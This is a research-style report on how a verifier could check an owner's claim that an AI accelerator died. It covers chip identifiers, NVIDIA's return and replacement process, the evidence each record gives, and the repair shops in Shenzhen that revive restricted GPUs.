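# Chain of custody for failed, returned and destroyed AI accelerators

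## How an AI accelerator leaves service and how it is identified

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as NVIDIA's A100 data-center graphics processor (GPU) or its successor, the H100. Companies install these chips by the thousand to train and run AI models. Because large AI projects depend on such chips, AI governance researchers have proposed ways to track them. One proposal is a usage log, which would record how much, or for what, an owner used each chip. The owner would have to keep the log or report it to an outside party. No regime in operation yet requires such a log.

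In any scheme of this kind, a chip's log will eventually stop. When the verifier, the party that checks the reports, asks why, the owner says the chip died. That may well be true, since chips do fail, but an owner who had sold the chip to a forbidden buyer or moved it to a building where nobody keeps logs would give the same answer.

A claimed death is an owner's statement that a particular chip has permanently stopped working or no longer exists. To check one, a verifier would want a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of who held an identified object, where and when, with both sides confirming each handover. This record only works if people can tell one H100 from another, even after it has failed, which is harder than it sounds.

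### Where a silent chip may be

A healthy chip may log nothing because it is idle. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer that the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications runs at the University of Illinois. Delta's H100s had a mean utilization of 20%, and some received no work at all, partly because the machine was new.

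An accelerator that has left service may be under repair by its owner or an outside workshop. It may have gone back to the vendor under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the vendor's approval for sending in a faulty product. It may still work and have a new owner. Someone may have stripped it for parts, in which case the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, can be reused while the rest of the board is scrapped. A failed accelerator can also sit in a storeroom for years and still be used if someone learns how to fix it. Or it may have been destroyed in a shredder, which is the only one of these outcomes that permanently rules out further use.

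It is also possible that nothing happened to the chip and someone turned off the record. Today's tools make this easy because NVIDIA designed them to help owners run their machines. The manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line program administrators use to monitor NVIDIA GPUs, describes an accounting mode that collects statistics on each computing process. Once the buffer is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. An administrator can also disable the mode or clear the record with a separate command. A verifier would need a usage log with protection that this one lacks.

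Logs can also have gaps for innocent reasons. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same supercomputer, mentions storage failures that lose records and servers that lock up before the driver can record the error. It reports 36 such lockups, 27 on A100 servers and nine on H100 servers. Delta limits the losses by sending its logs to central storage as they are generated. An operator who keeps logs only on the server itself should expect to lose more when it crashes.

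### Why a job interruption is not a dead chip

The later Delta study indicates how rarely an error means the end of a chip. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, both periods ending in March 2025. Cui and colleagues searched the system logs for XID errors, the numbered error messages of NVIDIA's driver, and kept the types that commonly disrupt work and call for an engineer. They found 14,821 such errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. They attributed a job's failure to the GPU if an error occurred in the 20 seconds before it. By that rule, GPU errors caused 3,359 jobs to fail.

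Over the same periods the operators replaced six GPUs. That is one replacement for every 2,800 or so errors.

Much of the gap comes from errors that can occur without faulty hardware or that a restart clears. Some 10,600 of the errors came from the memory management unit, the part of the GPU that translates memory addresses. A user's faulty program can trigger this error by trying to access an address that does not exist. Other errors do put the GPU out of action, but a restart clears them. In October 2022, a control processor on an A100 stopped responding, and the job on that GPU failed within a second. The operators drained the server, letting its other jobs finish and admitting no new ones, and then rebooted it. The outage lasted 23 hours. An uncorrectable memory error on an H100 took a server out for about 19 hours, after which it accepted jobs again. A different memory error on the same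 server took it out for two minutes. On average, returning a failed server to work took 0.88 hours for the A100s and 2.2 hours for the H100s.

Longer gaps in a GPU's logs also occur. The earlier Delta study reports a memory error that persisted for 17 days during testing because no monitoring was in place to prompt somebody to reset the GPU. A verifier who treated two weeks without a log as proof of permanent failure would have been wrong about this GPU, which needed a reset.

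One failing GPU can also leave gaps in the logs of working GPUs, because a reboot interrupts every GPU in the server. The A100 servers on Delta hold four or eight GPUs each, so a single fault can leave four or eight simultaneous gaps.

NVIDIA's driver reports that a GPU has "fallen off the bus" when it can no longer reach the GPU over its connection to the rest of the server. To any software, the GPU appears to be gone. Cui and colleagues recorded ten of these errors on the A100s. The usual cause, they note, is a loose connection or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling, so the chip itself may be fine.

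To decide whether a GPU has permanently failed, operators on Delta reboot the server and run a health check. If the server passes, it returns to service. If it fails, they take it out of service, test the GPU further and replace it if necessary. NVIDIA's manual lists the recommended actions that its software can report after a GPU fault: do nothing, reset the GPU, reboot the server, or first wind down some of the traffic or work. None of these values means permanent failure, so operators make that judgment themselves after resets have failed. The vendor then applies its own thresholds before accepting a return.

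### How many chips operators replace

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper on how the United States could check that exported chips stay where they should, puts the replacement rate on Delta at about 0.45% a year. Cui and colleagues do not state this figure, but it can be calculated from their data. The A100s accumulated 9.6 million GPU-hours and the H100s 2.1 million, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1,336 GPU-years. Six GPUs were replaced in that time, which is about 0.45% a year.

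The average combines different failure rates for the two models. Four A100s failed in 1,096 GPU-years, a little under 0.4% a year, while two H100s failed in 240 GPU-years, about 0.8% a year. This difference is weak evidence because the counts are so small. One more failed H100 would have raised that model's rate to 1.25%.

There are also reasons to think other fleets would see higher rates. The count leaves out the period before Delta entered regular operation, when the operators were testing the machine and replacing hardware, and errors were almost ten times as frequent. An owner who reports usage from the first day would have to explain those early failures as well. Delta's chips also ran under fairly mild conditions, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and water cooling that kept mean temperatures at 40°C or below. Finally, Delta's H100s are the GPU half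 of NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an H100 to an NVIDIA-designed CPU. Cui and colleagues warn that this closer integration may change how the GPUs fail compared with H100s sold separately.

Avellar and Grunewald use the 0.45% figure to show that data centers already replace chips routinely, in support of their proposal that the US government ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection. A rough figure is enough for that purpose, but it is a much weaker basis for judging whether a particular owner has reported too many chip failures. It can still indicate the size of a verifier's task. At this rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and the verifier would have to consider a separate claim for each chip.

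A replacement also shows the verifier only that a chip has left its socket, not where it went or whether it still worked. The four A100s on Delta had failed to boot, which suggests they were dead. The two H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and had failed at row remapping, the process by which a GPU substitutes spare rows of memory for faulty ones. When remapping fails, the GPU can sometimes keep running with the faulty memory closed off. The operators had good reason to remove these two, since they were too unreliable for a shared machine. But both may still have been able to compute, and an owner who could tolerate less reliable GPUs might have wanted them.

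### What carries a number on an H100

In an H100, the die sits in a package with its memory, and the package sits on a circuit board. The board comes in two main forms, a card that plugs into a standard expansion slot (PCIe) and a flat module that fits a dedicated socket (SXM). In larger servers, eight SXM modules sit on a baseboard inside a chassis with processors, power supplies and fans. When people refer to the chip's serial number, they usually mean the board's.

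The serial number is the identifier that a person can check without any equipment. According to NVIDIA's guide to finding it (2023), all of the company's GPUs carry the number on a visible label with a bar code. On an H100 card, the label is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket. Software can also report the number if the server is running an operating system and NVIDIA's driver, and according to the nvidia-smi manual, this number matches the printed one. Administrators can sometimes also get the number from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used to manage a server remotely. The guide shows how to find it on controllers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo, and through Redfish, a standard interface for querying them. NVIDIA notes that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number.

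It is safer to assume that an accelerator's serial number belongs to the board than to the die. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_serial*, a reference page for programmers, calls it the "board/module serial number", and the nvidia-smi manual warns that two GPUs on one board may share a number. NVIDIA's guide is less clear. Its sample Redfish record for an A100-generation GPU module lists the serial number under the GPU device and gives only a part number for the board. But the same digits also appear in the sample record for the baseboard, so they are evidently placeholders. The distinction matters when a repairer moves a die to another board, because the working silicon is then identified by a different serial number and the old number stays with the scrap.

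Two further identifiers exist only in software. The UUID is a long string that NVIDIA describes as globally unique and immutable, and it matches no label on the board. The Per Device Identifier is a 64-bit number that, according to the manual, is guaranteed to be unique to the GPU. An identifier fixed in the die would meet a verifier's needs because it would stay with the silicon from board to board, but it is unclear from NVIDIA's definitions whether either of these is fixed in that way. The guide also does not describe any number marked on the die itself.

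A part number identifies a kind of board or GPU so that a technician can order the right spare. Thousands of H100s can share one part number, so it can't identify an individual unit.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | How to read it | If the chip has no power | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | NVIDIA | By eye or scanner; also through the driver and some management controllers | The label stays readable | Board or module |
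| UUID | NVIDIA | Through the driver | Nothing to read, unless someone recorded it earlier | Not stated |
| Per Device Identifier | NVIDIA | Through the driver | Nothing to read, unless someone recorded it earlier | Not stated |
| Board part number | NVIDIA | Through the driver; through Redfish on some servers | Earlier records only, and these show the type of board | Board |
| Baseboard serial number | NVIDIA | Through Redfish on some servers | Does not depend on any one GPU | Eight-GPU baseboard |
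| Chassis serial number | Normally the server maker | Through the driver on some servers | Does not depend on any one GPU | Server |
| Attestation key | The chip maker | Nobody reads it; a working chip proves that it holds it | No proof possible | A component inside the device, not specified |

The board also has a small memory, which NVIDIA calls the InfoROM, that keeps its contents when the power is off. According to NVIDIA's programming reference *Device Queries*, the InfoROM stores the board's part number, and a related query returns the total time in seconds that the GPU's driver has been loaded. The GPU also keeps lifetime counts of memory errors, which nvidia-smi cannot clear on the A100 and later models.

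A verifier could compare these counters with the owner's records. If an owner has logged 9,000 hours of use for a chip that later turns up in working order with 14,000 hours on its driver counter, the owner would need to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, because the driver can be loaded while the GPU is idle. The comparison is only possible if the GPU still runs well enough to respond to the query, and NVIDIA's manual describes no procedure for reading the InfoROM on a board that will not start.

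### Finding the chip behind a failed slot

When a GPU stops responding, the server usually still records where it was. Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a support page for one of its eight-GPU H100 servers, lists the events that the management controller logs when the system fails to detect a GPU. One event reports a fault in a named slot. Another gives the bus position, the slot number, and codes for the vendor and device type. Neither includes a serial number or UUID, so these events by themselves do not identify the individual GPU.

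Even locating a failed module takes some care, because Lenovo's management controller numbers the GPU slots from 17 to 24, while the sockets are numbered from 1 to 8 in a different order. Slot 17 is socket 5 and slot 21 is socket 1, so a technician who assumes the orders match will remove a healthy module.

Identifying a chip from its slot requires a record, made before the failure, that links the two. Support engineers already use such records. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* covers the case where software output shows a faulty GPU but the customer cannot tell which card it is. The engineer takes the serial number from that output and finds it in a diagnostic file exported from the server, next to a slot number. Dell notes that the UUID would also work, but the serial number is easier to search for.

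A verifier could work through the same steps in the opposite direction. An earlier inventory shows which serial number was in which slot, and the event log shows which slot failed. Somebody then removes the module and reads its label. If all three agree, the verifier has a plausible candidate for the failed chip. In today's data centers, however, the owner produces the inventory, keeps the event log and removes the module, so agreement is weak evidence unless somebody else copied at least one of the three records before the chip failed.

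How the usage log identifies each chip also matters. In the Delta study, Cui and colleagues identify each GPU by its server and bus address. That is sensible for a reliability study but would be a mistake for a verifier, because the address belongs to the position rather than the chip. If an operator replaces a GPU, a log organized by address continues without a gap and doesn't show that the original chip left. A log organized by serial number or UUID would show one chip's records ending and another's beginning.

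### Proof that only a working chip can give

A more basic weakness of labels and inventories is that people can fake them. Avellar and Grunewald describe serial-number swapping, in which someone removes the identifier from one chip and attaches it to another, and warn of replicas that carry the right numbers. Software output is no safer if the verifier sees only a text file that the owner sent.

Attestation is the usual way to confirm a chip's identity. It is a cryptographic proof that a working chip produces with a secret key held inside it. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip uses the key to compute a response that depends on that number, and the verifier checks the response against information that the manufacturer has published or stored about the key. Replaying an old response fails because each challenge is new, and a forged sticker fails because it can't supply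 the key. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from the powered-on chip as confirmation.

This works well for chips that the owner says are running, but it cannot verify a claim that a chip is dead. A dead chip cannot respond, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in shipping or in a warehouse cannot take part in the exchange either. The verifier therefore cannot distinguish between a shredded H100, a broken one on a shelf and a working one that somebody has unplugged.

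Attestation can still show that a chip declared dead is working. If the owner declared a chip dead in March and it gives a valid response in June, either the declaration was false or someone has repaired the chip since. But this requires the chip to be connected to a network where someone requests attestation, and an owner with something to hide will keep it off such a network. A lack of response therefore never confirms that a chip is dead.

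Whether the key can reveal that a die has been transplanted depends on where the key is stored. Avellar and Grunewald write that it is embedded in each device, and in their plan for checking the location of chips they mention storing keys in a trusted platform module (a dedicated security component) or something similar. A key inside the die would move with it to a new board and reveal a transplant that the serial number conceals, but a key in a separate component would stay on the old board.

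### Three claims inside one statement

The statement "that chip died" can contain up to three claims: that this object is the chip in question, that it cannot work, and that it no longer exists. A verifier has to treat them separately because different evidence bears on each.

If an accelerator still exists, inspectors can check its identity even when it won't switch on. Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the government would name a chip by serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The owner could ship a dead H100 as easily as a working one, and staff could compare its label with their records. But a dead chip cannot attest, so staff would have to rely mostly on the label check, which Avellar and Grunewald regard as only a first screen. That check would show that the owner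 has a board with the right label. Confirming that it is the original board, with the original die, would take closer examination and better factory records.

Confirming an accelerator's identity does not establish its condition. An H100 with an authentic label and an unbroken history may still work. Showing that it cannot work requires a test, and the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. An owner may honestly report that a GPU does not start when it would start in a different server or after a contact was cleaned, or may deliberately keep it from starting. "Cannot work" may mean that the GPU does not work in its present server, that the vendor is unwilling to repair it, or that nobody could repair it, even with enough patience and donor parts. Its computing capacity is permanently lost only in the last case, which is the hardest to demonstrate because it requires showing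 that nobody else could repair the GPU.

When an owner claims that a chip has been destroyed, a verifier no longer needs to test its condition but also has no chip to examine. An owner who keeps a dead chip can show it to one inspector and later to another who distrusts the first. After destruction, the owner has only records to show, because shredding the board also destroys the serial number. Those records must establish both that something was destroyed and that it was this chip. The evidence of the chip's identity has to come from shortly before the destruction, while the label was still on the board and someone other than the owner could read it.

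## NVIDIA's return process for failed data-center GPUs

When an owner returns a failed GPU to the vendor, someone outside the owner's company handles the chip. That helps a verifier, because a dead chip cannot attest and the owner's paperwork is weak evidence. But the owner makes most of the early records in a return, and some contracts let the failed GPU stay on site after the vendor replaces it.

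NVIDIA sells complete servers under the name DGX and also supplies GPUs to companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, which install them in their own servers. A failed H100 in a DGX server is the easiest case to follow, because the customer deals with NVIDIA throughout.

### From the first error to the diagnostic log

An administrator usually learns of the fault from a crashed job, an XID error or a GPU missing from the server's device list. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* tells support teams to drain the server and report the problem if a GPU has fallen off the bus. But after many uncorrectable memory errors, draining the server and resetting the GPU is enough.

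If the problem persists, the administrator runs nvidia-bug-report.sh, a script included with the driver that gathers system logs, a list of attached devices and the output of nvidia-smi into one file. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) asks customers to run the script immediately after the fault. If the script hangs, it asks them to power the machine off and on, run the script again and send both files. Roark's *How-To Interpret NVIDIA Bug Report Output*, a help page from the cloud company Crusoe, describes the memory error counts and the row-remapping status in the file as critical for deciding whether a GPU needs replacement. On Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's, the script leaves out low-level hardware data, including the values of internal registers, according to Google Cloud's *Genera un informe de errores de NVIDIA para las GPU Blackwell*.

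The next step is the field diagnostic, a more thorough hardware test that checks the GPU's processing units, data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. The 2023 guide is an older version, but NVIDIA still calls this diagnostic authoritative in its current triage guide and says a return usually cannot start without it.

The test produces a binary log file for NVIDIA's engineers. According to NVIDIA's *HW Field Diag* (2023), the file's name contains the result and the board's serial number, as in "fieldiag_FAIL_1234567.log". If the administrator tests several cards at once, the name contains only the first GPU's serial number, so in an eight-GPU server, a file marked as a failure could carry a healthy GPU's serial number.

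This log links a serial number to a failed test, so it is evidence about both the chip's identity and its condition. But the owner runs the test on their own machine and could rename the file. Forging the binary contents would be harder, though an owner may not need to, because a fault elsewhere in the server can make a healthy GPU look dead, and the owner could cause one on purpose. *GPU Hardware Failure* summarizes 652 support tickets from Exxact, a company that builds GPU servers and workstations. It cites more than 200 of them for problems in motherboards, slots, power supplies and similar parts that looked like GPU failures.

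NVIDIA asks customers to rule out the rest of the server by checking the power cables, reseating the board, trying a known good board in its place and, if possible, trying the suspect board in another machine. If the fault moves with the board, the board is probably faulty. An honest owner has good reason to run these checks because they speed up approval of the return. A verifier who receives only the owner's account cannot tell whether anyone ran them.

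Some GPUs are too badly damaged to run the diagnostic. For these, NVIDIA asks the customer to report any visible damage and describe in writing how the product failed, how often, which application was running and how to reproduce the fault. The chips most likely to be dead can therefore have the weakest evidence at this stage, because there is no test result and the vendor has only the owner's account until it examines the board.

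### When faulty memory qualifies a GPU for return

NVIDIA's published numerical limits for memory faults are a good example of a technical test of failure. A GPU's memory consists of banks, each with many rows of cells. The GPU stores extra bits with its data, called error-correcting code (ECC), which let it correct small errors. An error too large to correct triggers row remapping, which replaces the faulty row with a spare at the next reset.

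Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU qualifies for return if its row-remapping failure flag is on and the field diagnostic confirms it. An H100 can replace eight rows with uncorrectable errors in one bank without turning on the flag. An error that requires a ninth replacement in that bank turns it on. So does an error in a row the GPU has already remapped, even if the bank has had far fewer than eight replacements. The whole GPU also has a limit of 512 remappings, which it can reach only if the faults are spread over at least 64 banks.

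Blackwell GPUs can attempt one more repair. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sends data through separate channels, some of which may be spare. On the third attempt to remap a row in the same bank, the GPU tries to switch to a spare channel if it has one. If this works, the GPU is ready for use again; otherwise, it keeps remapping rows until the failure flag comes on. A series of faults that would send an H100 back to the vendor could therefore leave a Blackwell GPU in service, so a verifier comparing return rates should treat the two generations separately.

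NVIDIA sets separate limits for the L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory on the die. If the cache uses parity, which detects errors but can't correct them, the GPU qualifies for return after more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in one address bank. It qualifies after more than two if the cache uses a code that can correct single-bit errors.

This rule is useful to a verifier because the GPU itself counts the remappings. Administrators can read the failure flag with nvidia-smi or through the server's separate management hardware. If a verifier had copies of the remapping counts from before the failure, a claim of worn-out memory on a chip with a clean history would deserve a closer look. The clean history would not prove the claim false, because a replacement row can itself fail soon after the first error.

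However, the flag is a criterion for warranty service, and a GPU can meet it and still be able to compute. This may have been true of the two H100s that Delta's operators replaced. A confirmed flag is good evidence that the vendor would take the GPU back, but much weaker evidence that it is unusable.

### Approval and replacement

The customer sends the files to NVIDIA with a support case. According to NVIDIA's enterprise support guide, a return starts only after an NVIDIA engineer has confirmed that the customer is entitled to support and that troubleshooting has shown a need for the return. The customer then receives a notification and can track the return on NVIDIA's support portal.

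NVIDIA's approval of the return is the first record that the owner cannot produce alone, but it is based mainly on files the owner supplied, since the engineer can approve the return without seeing the GPU. The support entitlement may include the product's serial number, in which case NVIDIA had a record of the unit before it failed. Entitlements do not pass to a new owner, and NVIDIA may end them when the hardware changes owners. A second-hand buyer of an H100 may therefore have no support contract to return it under, so a missing NVIDIA record does not prove that a claim is false.

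NVIDIA can send a replacement GPU before it gets the faulty one back, so the customer has both for a time. This is known as advance replacement. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the new part ships by the next business day after approval. In *Value Add Support Services*, NVIDIA also offers replacement within four hours, with support from more than 50 service centers worldwide.

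The customer then has ten days from delivery to hand the old part to the carrier in NVIDIA's packaging. If the customer misses the deadline, NVIDIA treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices it at the current list price. NVIDIA can extend the deadline or waive the return in writing.

These terms give owners a good reason to return failed GPUs, but an owner could still keep a partly working H100 by paying the invoice, and might even profit if a forbidden buyer would pay more for the chip. Failure to return parts can also release NVIDIA from its support obligations, which would matter more to an owner with thousands of GPUs. The approval and the delivery of the new part look the same whether or not the old one was returned, so a verifier would also have to ask about invoices and waivers.

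The owner also meets the ten-day rule once the carrier has the parcel. The carrier's record is independent of the owner, but it describes only the parcel, and nobody at the carrier checks the serial number of what is inside.

For some networking equipment under its limited warranty, NVIDIA ships a replacement only after it receives the defective unit, a process that *References and Guidelines* calls a "factory RMA". A reply in *Questions*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the same order for the DGX Spark, a desktop computer. This order is safer than advance replacement because NVIDIA must receive something before it ships the replacement, rather than only approve the request.

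A technician's visit may provide some of the missing evidence. NVIDIA leaves GPUs off its list of parts that customers can replace themselves in a DGX H100 or H200. Its standard DGX support includes an on-site engineer for parts that need a technician, according to a March 2026 datasheet. An engineer who removed the GPU and recorded its serial number would be an outside witness while the label is still readable and the slot is known. NVIDIA would have to require this record as part of the visit and keep it for the verifier.

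### Returns through server makers

The process is longer for an H100 in another company's server. Under the *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), NVIDIA helps diagnose the fault, but if the GPU hardware is faulty, the customer must arrange the return through the server's manufacturer. NVIDIA's accompanying list of support packages (2025) includes troubleshooting for H100, H200 and Blackwell modules but return services only for networking products.

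Several companies may handle one fault. Exxact's *HGX Field Diagnostic Tool Usage/Examples* describes an eight-GPU H100 system that recognized only three of its four NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs to one another. Supermicro supplied the diagnostic software and specified the tests, and Exxact ran them. One of the failed tests properly identified only two of the eight GPUs. An owner could have presented that result as evidence that six GPUs had failed, though the reported problem was with a switch.

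If the server maker forwards a returned GPU to NVIDIA, the chain of custody includes at least two receiving companies, each with its own case number. A verifier could connect their records only if both had noted the GPU's serial number. The server maker might instead keep the GPU, and NVIDIA would then have no record of the return.

The returned part may be larger than the one that failed. Dell describes removing a single H100 from the baseboard by releasing four screws and lifting out the GPU and its heat sink together. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* also treats the two as one part. But Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* also provides for returning the whole assembly of eight Blackwell GPUs, which takes two people and a lifting device to remove. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a discussion on NVIDIA's forum, a customer with one bad GPU in a Gigabyte server expected the company to replace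 the entire tray.

Returning an eight-GPU baseboard because one GPU failed also removes up to seven working GPUs from the owner's custody. The working GPUs' logs stop too, and the owner would be wrong to report those GPUs as dead. Delta's rate implies about 450 replacements a year for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. If each replacement led to the return of a different baseboard, about 3,600 GPUs would leave the owner's custody each year. The verifier would need all eight serial numbers from each baseboard, preferably recorded before it was packed.

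How often this happens is unclear. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Support process for GPU failure in HGX system*, the user ugurbas asked how the company handles one failed GPU out of eight and was told to open a support case.

The 2025 support terms may give NVIDIA evidence from before a claimed failure. Customers register their products, with the installation address where applicable, and check their inventory with NVIDIA each year. NVIDIA also reserves the right to audit the inventory on site. These checks are meant to ensure that NVIDIA charges for the right number of products, and the audit clauses do not mention serial numbers. If the inventories did list serial numbers, NVIDIA would have a copy of the owner's records from before the claimed failure.

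### Replaced parts that stay with the owner

Some customers pay to keep failed parts instead of returning them. NVIDIA calls this media retention and offers it to customers who worry that a failed component still contains sensitive data. The basic version covers solid-state drives. *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a comprehensive version for DGX A100 and H100 servers, which applies to data "in all components within the covered system". That wording seems broad enough to include GPUs, but NVIDIA limits the service to "eligible components" and does not list them in that document.

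If a GPU is eligible for media retention, NVIDIA approves the return and sends a replacement, but the faulty GPU stays in the owner's building. The owner can then show a genuine RMA number for a GPU that no vendor has received, so a verifier would have to inspect the retained GPU or follow it to a destruction contractor. Owners may have sound reasons for this arrangement, and a bank or military user might well insist on it.

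On-site spares can also make the records harder to match. Under NVIDIA's on-site spares program, DGX customers buy spare parts in advance and manage the stock themselves. NVIDIA describes these parts as customer-replaceable units, and the DGX H100 manual excludes GPUs from that category, so the program probably does not supply spare H100s. But any owner who does keep spare GPUs can replace a failed one the same day. The new chip's log then begins before a vendor has approved or shipped anything, and the vendor's replacement later goes into storage. A verifier would need to count the spares as well as the installed chips, because an owner could otherwise report a working GPU as failed and keep it in storage.

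### The vendor's receiving record

Once a faulty GPU reaches the vendor, the owner no longer controls the records made about it. NVIDIA requires a valid RMA number on every DGX return, so its staff can match each parcel to a case. Neither the 2023 RMA guide nor the support guide's section on returns explains whether staff also scan the serial number on the board. If they scan only the RMA number, an owner could send a different broken H100 without being caught at this point, whereas if they also read the board's label, the owner would have to forge that too.

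A receiving record is therefore the best single piece of evidence in the return process, if it contains the board's serial number and the verifier gets it directly from the vendor. No public channel exists for this. NVIDIA's portal lets customers follow their own returns, but a verifier who relied on a customer's screenshot would again have to trust the owner.

| Record | Who makes it | Could the owner produce it alone? | Claim it supports |
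|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-report file | Owner, with NVIDIA's script | Yes | Condition, weakly; identity if it includes the serial number |
| Field diagnostic log | Owner, with NVIDIA's software | Yes | Condition and identity, if the owner tested one card alone |
| Written account of the fault | Owner | Yes | Condition, on the owner's word |
| RMA approval | NVIDIA or server maker | No, but it relies on the owner's files | Condition; identity if it names the serial number |
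| Delivery of the replacement | Vendor and carrier | No | None; it concerns the new part |
| Collection of the old part | Carrier | No, but the owner packs the box | None; it shows that a parcel left |
| Receiving record | Vendor | No | Identity, if staff read the board's label |
| Vendor's test or failure analysis | Vendor | No | Condition |
| Record of scrapping | Vendor or its contractor | No | That the chip no longer exists |

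NVIDIA is only partly independent of the GPUs' owners. It wants to keep its large customers, so a verifier might hesitate to rely on it in a dispute with one of them. Still, an owner making a false claim would need NVIDIA's help, and an auditor could examine NVIDIA's stock and shipping records. This safeguard is missing when the owner is also the vendor. Google, for example, designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, and runs many of them in its own data centers. A failed TPU there could go from the server to a Google repair bench without reaching an outside company. For AMD's accelerators, the same comparison would have to use AMD's terms, because NVIDIA's deadlines and thresholds do not apply to them.

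### After the vendor has the GPU

A GPU returned to NVIDIA may still work. According to its 2023 guide, NVIDIA examines returned GPUs to reproduce the failure and find its cause. NVIDIA's tests are much stronger evidence than the owner's log because NVIDIA can put the board in a server it knows to be good.

When a GPU passes the field diagnostic, NVIDIA takes this as a sign that the hardware is sound and that the problem may lie in the software. It still asks customers for data on such cases because the diagnostic may have missed something. Exxact found that some GPUs passed its bench tests but still needed replacement after customers had reproduced the fault. It links 19 of its 652 GPU-failure tickets, about 3%, to returns in which it found no trouble. Many of those tickets concern workstation and gaming cards, so the figure is weak evidence about H100s.

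When an owner reports a failure in good faith and the returned GPU turns out to work, the owner looks less reliable than is fair. A verifier could avoid this by recording the chip as "returned" when it leaves and changing its status only after the vendor reports a result.

A returned GPU that NVIDIA has repaired, or that never had a fault, may then go to another customer, because the DGX terms allow NVIDIA to use "new or refurbished parts or units" for repairs. Others may go straight to scrap or to a failure-analysis laboratory, where engineers sometimes have to cut a chip open to find the defect. The 2023 guide gives no figures for these outcomes and does not specify whether a repaired board keeps its serial number. If it does, a verifier who later finds the same number in use can trace it back through the vendor. If NVIDIA gives the board a new number, only NVIDIA can connect the working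 GPU with the one whose log stopped.

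## Repair shops in Shenzhen and the return of dead GPUs to use

NVIDIA has a record of the GPUs returned to it, but owners in China cannot return a failed A100 or H100. The US government banned sales of both chips to China in September 2022, before the H100 launched, and NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products there. Chinese companies still use these chips, and when one fails they can take it to an independent repair shop.

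BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, said that around a dozen companies offered such repairs. That count and much of the detail come from two firms in Shenzhen that Reuters did not name. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company for this work, which they said repaired up to 500 AI chips a month at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800). The other had switched that year from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It said it could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of a GPU's original price. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but the sources wanted to avoid attention from the US and Chinese governments.

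The larger firm advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data center to check repairs. If the firm uses the room this way, its repaired GPUs have passed a much harder test than switching on.

The firms reported these volumes themselves, and both figures are maximums, not averages. Reuters does not mention checking them against invoices. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* combines the 500 chips a month claimed by one firm with the dozen firms. Twelve firms working at that rate would repair 72,000 chips a year, but the only other firm to give a number claimed less than half that rate. Together the two firms claim at most 8,400 a year.

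Industry sources also told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. Taken literally, that means 20% to 50% of chips need one each year, while Delta's operators replaced about 0.45%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a GPU with a worn fan needs a repair but is not dead, and some of the chips in China had been running around the clock for years. A verifier should still expect more repairs than permanent failures, perhaps many more.

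Reports from 2026 suggest that old chips have become more worth repairing, though they give no new figures for repair volumes. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, several times the repair fee. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), Washington eased its controls on the H200, the H100's successor, but attached conditions that have made shipments hard to approve. Demand for the restricted chips continues. In a review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and similar documents, reported in The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026), Reuters found over 23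 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) of projects built around H100s, H200s and H800s. That sum includes buildings and unfinished plans, so it does not show how many chips are involved.

### Which faults a shop can repair

Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* sorts the likely faults into those a shop can fix and those it can't. The writer inferred part of the list from the Reuters report, though accounts of individual repairs support some of those inferences.

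Many GPU faults occur outside the die, which may survive them. Fans wear out, and the thermal paste between the chip and its cooler dries. Connector pins on SXM modules get damaged or oxidize. The power-delivery circuit, which converts the server's supply to the voltages the GPU needs, contains many small components, and the failure of one can stop the whole board. The solder joints between the GPU's package and the board can also crack.

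3DTested's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes an H200 card worth about $30,000 that would not power on because someone had apparently forced the power cable in and bent most of the connector's pins. An independent shop, Northwest Repair, fixed the connector, and the card worked again. Before the repair, the card could not have run NVIDIA's field diagnostic, and its owner could honestly have said it was dead.

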